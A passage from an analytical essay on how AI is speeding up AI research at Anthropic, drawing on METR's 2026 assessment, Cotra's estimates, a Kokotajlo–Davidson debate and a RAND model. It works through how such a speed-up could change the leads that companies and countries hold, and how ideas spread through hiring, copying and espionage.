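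The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than the rest of research.

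When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors, in which case automation is already lengthening a company's lead. But METR had scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and presumably not for anyone else's, so the competitors may only look slower.

The result depends heavily on those unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The public record of leads may therefore miss the period when automation begins to matter.

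A doubling is also different from a process that keeps accelerating by itself. Cunningham and others have argued that the feedback loops in AI research aren't yet strong enough to sustain that kind of acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months but wasn't confident of this.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

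If progress has doubled, each researcher must have sped up far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If total growth doubles while compute grows at its old rate, better methods must supply three times as much growth as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

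Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In the simple formula Cotra uses, the two matter equally:

Rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Working faster also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

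Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about twelve, in informal polls. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Cotra's estimate assumes that the doubling is real and that labour and compute matter equally. If experiments depended more on compute, the researchers would have needed an even larger speed-up.

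If AI greatly sped up AI research, competitors would gain less by hiring the leader's researchers. A researcher can take her ideas and judgement to a new job, but not her employer's unreleased model. If AI made her ten times as fast at the old company and makes her only five times as fast at the new one, she will get half as much done. Hiring from the leader would still spread ideas, but it would do less to spread the ability to find new ones.

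### One company with 130 ideas a month

In the original two-country example, the leader finds 30 ideas a month, the other home companies find 40 between them, and foreign companies find 30. Ideas take three months to reach another home company and nine months to cross the border. Suppose AI raises the leader's output to 130 ideas a month while every other company's output stays the same.

The leader's advantage over its home rival grows from 30 ideas to 330, but its lead in time grows only from 0.3 months to 1.65, because the rival also receives far more ideas each month. The rival's lag still can't exceed the three-month delay. The best foreign company falls 5.9 months behind, and could fall as far as nine.

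The results depend on who else automates and on whether the old delays still hold:

| Who automates research | Lead over the home rival, in months | Lead over the best foreign company, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3 | 2.85 |
| The leader | 1.65 | 5.9 |
| The leader, whose ideas now take nine months to reach anyone | 5.55 | 5.9 |
| All home companies, equally | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| All companies everywhere, equally | 0.3 | 2.85 |

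If all the home companies automate, the leader's home rival is less than two weeks behind and the best foreign company is six months behind, which is the clearest national lead in the table. If only the leader automates and its discoveries stop reaching its neighbours early, the national lead is almost as long, but nearly all of it belongs to one company.

If AI automates research equally everywhere, the leads stay the same in months, as noted earlier, but more progress happens in each month. If every company's research runs ten times as fast, the national lead of 2.85 months equals more than two years of progress at the old pace. If AI also makes ideas spread ten times as fast, the lead shrinks to about nine days, which equals 2.85 months of progress at the old pace.

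### Can copying keep up?

Kokotajlo expects the delays to stay long. In an online discussion with Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, he argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at a human pace. If China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, each month would bring more than eight years of ordinary progress, but American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a new Chinese product and build their own version. Even if they managed it in a month or two, he thought the copy would probably already be obsolete.

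Davidson replied that someone copying a technology starts with more clues than its inventor had, such as the product itself or a public demonstration. He saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying. He agreed that spying would become harder once AI systems replaced human staff, but doubted that spies had ever done much to spread technology. He guessed that OpenAI's sales and publications had spread the ideas behind o1 more than theft had.

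Part of the disagreement disappeared when Kokotajlo realised they were imagining different followers. He had been thinking of human engineers facing a country with superhuman AI. He accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if the followers had equally good AI. But he thought a follower six months behind would have much worse AI. In AI 2027, a scenario he co-wrote, a project that far behind doesn't have AI as good as the best human researchers when the leader is progressing 100 times as fast as people could.

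Davidson accepted that a six-month lead would be enormous in a takeoff like that. He estimated that the leader would have roughly a million times as much effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as extra chips. He found it quite plausible that a country using AI six months out of date would copy too slowly to catch up. But he expected the explosive phase to end eventually, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's.

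How far behind a follower starts therefore matters a lot, and this may favour other companies in the leader's country. Other American companies have typically matched a record-setting model in a month and a half to three months, and Chinese companies in about six months. As research accelerates, a company six weeks behind may have AI good enough to copy the leader's work while that work is still useful, but a company six months behind may not. The gap between countries could then widen while the companies in the leading country stayed close together.

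Copying can't keep rivals close at every speed, though. At 100 times the normal pace, six weeks would bring more than eleven years of ordinary progress, and a company across town could find it almost as hard to catch up as one abroad. At the pace METR estimated, six weeks bring about three months of ordinary progress. Copying is still worthwhile at that speed, so the evidence so far fits Davidson's account better than Kokotajlo's. It doesn't show which of them would be right about a takeoff fifty times faster.

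### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson (2025) explored the possibility that a country far enough ahead in AI might grow until it produced more than the rest of the world combined, without conquering anyone. A country with a quarter of world output would have to triple its economy while the others stood still. If its economy doubled every three months, that would take less than five months. At the same rate, a company with a thousandth of world output would need about ten doublings, or two and a half years, giving everyone else far longer to catch up or intervene.

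Kokotajlo thought even a small country such as Israel might manage it with a six-month head start, if nobody started a war or imposed a trade embargo. A single company might too. It could earn money from software, drugs and films designed by its AI, then spend it on raw materials and labour to build robot factories. It would keep its best AI for itself and sell the second best. Once its factories could build more factories, it would no longer need this income.

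Davidson raised the problem of suppliers such as ASML, a Dutch company whose chipmaking machines an AI company would badly want and could not easily replace. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff, win over its suppliers or hack into it. Davidson doubted that hacking would achieve much, since a lot of ASML's knowledge is on computers with no internet connection or in people's heads. He thought rebuilding its machines from scratch would take the leader many months.

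Davidson also asked why the gains would stay within one country. If an American AI company sells its models to everyone, a German manufacturer can use them just as an American one can. Factories that American companies build in Germany add to German output, and Germany can tax them. He thought that unless the AI company outgrew the world by itself, the United States would outgrow everyone else only if its government substantially restricted trade.

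Competition at home could make such restrictions harder to maintain. Davidson pointed out that two closely matched American companies would both want German customers, including those who used AI to copy American technology. A single company that made its own products would have strong reason to refuse those customers. A company's short lead over its domestic rivals can therefore weaken the country's lead over other countries.

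Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how quickly factories could multiply. Davidson was unsure whether the stock of machines and buildings could double in under three months so soon after the explosion in AI research. If doubling took years, other countries would get comparable AI before they fell too far behind in industry to catch up. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to overlap with the explosion in research, so that a country with a six-month lead could be too far ahead to catch by the time others matched its AI. Neither had much evidence, because no economy has ever doubled nearly that fast.

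### When a lead feeds itself

A country may be able to gain a permanent lead without an explosion in AI research. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) defines the term as a regime in which a lead widens through ordinary economic activity until the follower has no policy left that could close the gap in time. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it describes an ability to dominate that comes from having more resources, whether or not the leader wants to use that ability.

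Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. This feedback can widen the gaps, but ideas also spread to the follower, and investment takes time to adjust.

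Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with widely varying assumptions and found two main patterns. In one, the lead erodes because technology spreads and investment is slow. In the other, the feedbacks pass a critical strength, and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. AI that speeds up AI research is enough to produce the second pattern, but reinvested profits and experience from use can also produce it. A follower has a better chance of stopping those slower feedbacks than of stopping an explosion in research, and in either case it does better to act while the gap is small.

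The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that it works reliably, with no accidents, misuse or loss of control. An appendix relaxes the assumption about workers, and the advantage can still arise. The model also holds the strengths of the feedbacks constant, though they could easily change as governments react.

Sytsma's model treats each bloc as a single actor, so it doesn't cover which company inside the leading bloc is ahead. A much simpler calculation can add this. Suppose feedback adds 12 percent a month to any lead, while the spread of ideas removes 20 percent a month from a company's lead over domestic rivals but only 8 percent from its country's lead over other countries. The company's lead then halves in about eight months, while the country's doubles in about eighteen. With feedback of 5 percent, both leads would shrink, and with 25 percent, both would grow.

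If ideas spread faster within a country than between countries, there is a range of feedback strengths in which only national leads last. Nobody has measured where today's AI industry falls. The 2026 speed-up at Anthropic suggests that feedback is getting stronger, but ideas may also be spreading faster or slower than before.

### What could close the channels, or open them

So far Anthropic hasn't reduced the number of people who could take its secrets elsewhere. It tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Junior employees fell from 21 to 14 percent of its technical staff, but it hired more technical people overall. In the earlier example, a rival waited an average of 2.4 months to hire someone who knew a common method. If three times as many people knew the method, the wait would fall to 0.8 months.

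People are also still closely involved in the work. By August 2026, agents directed by employees were putting in six times as many hours as the employees. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to answer or approve something. People who approve an agent's work will usually understand much of it, and they can still resign and take that knowledge with them.

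This could change if AI needed less supervision. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If all 100 knew a secret and left at the same rate as before, a particular rival would hire one of them every 4.8 months on average. If only ten knew it, the average wait would be four years. But each of the ten would be extremely valuable to a competitor, so they would probably get better offers and leave more often than researchers do today.

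Keeping the best models for internal use protects them from distillation and imitation. This holds back domestic and foreign rivals alike, so it tends to lengthen company leads. A company under commercial pressure can't do this indefinitely, but it could use a model for a few months of research before selling it. If the model doubled the pace of research, three months of exclusive use would produce as much progress as six months at the old pace.

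Since theft mostly helps foreign companies, better security probably does more for the country's lead than for the company's. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal by the time AI has doubled the company's pace of research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed that point, while Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

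Automation makes espionage more damaging to a national lead. Suppose that in the example with 130 ideas a month, spies cut the time ideas take to get from home companies to foreign ones from nine months to three. The national lead would fall from 5.9 months to 0.8, and the best foreign company would overtake the leader's home rival. A thief who stole the weights of an AI that does research would gain the equivalent of much of the leader's research staff, but would need enough chips to run as many copies. For scale, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August.

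Anthropic also keeps details of its own speed-up secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company removed so much from METR's report partly because the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. The cuts keep those details from both OpenAI and DeepSeek.

Outside evaluators could become a new way for methods to spread between companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place people from several organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. If one of those organisations also worked inside a competitor, its staff would know both companies' methods. They would have strong reasons to keep quiet, since they could lose access everywhere after one leak.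 But they can change jobs, and people who work inside Californian companies as evaluators are likely to live nearby.

Evaluators can also spread useful knowledge without revealing any secrets. METR has publicly concluded that AI is probably responsible for most of a doubling in one company's progress. That conclusion gives every other developer a reason to put more compute into automating research, and foreign companies could read it the same day as American ones.
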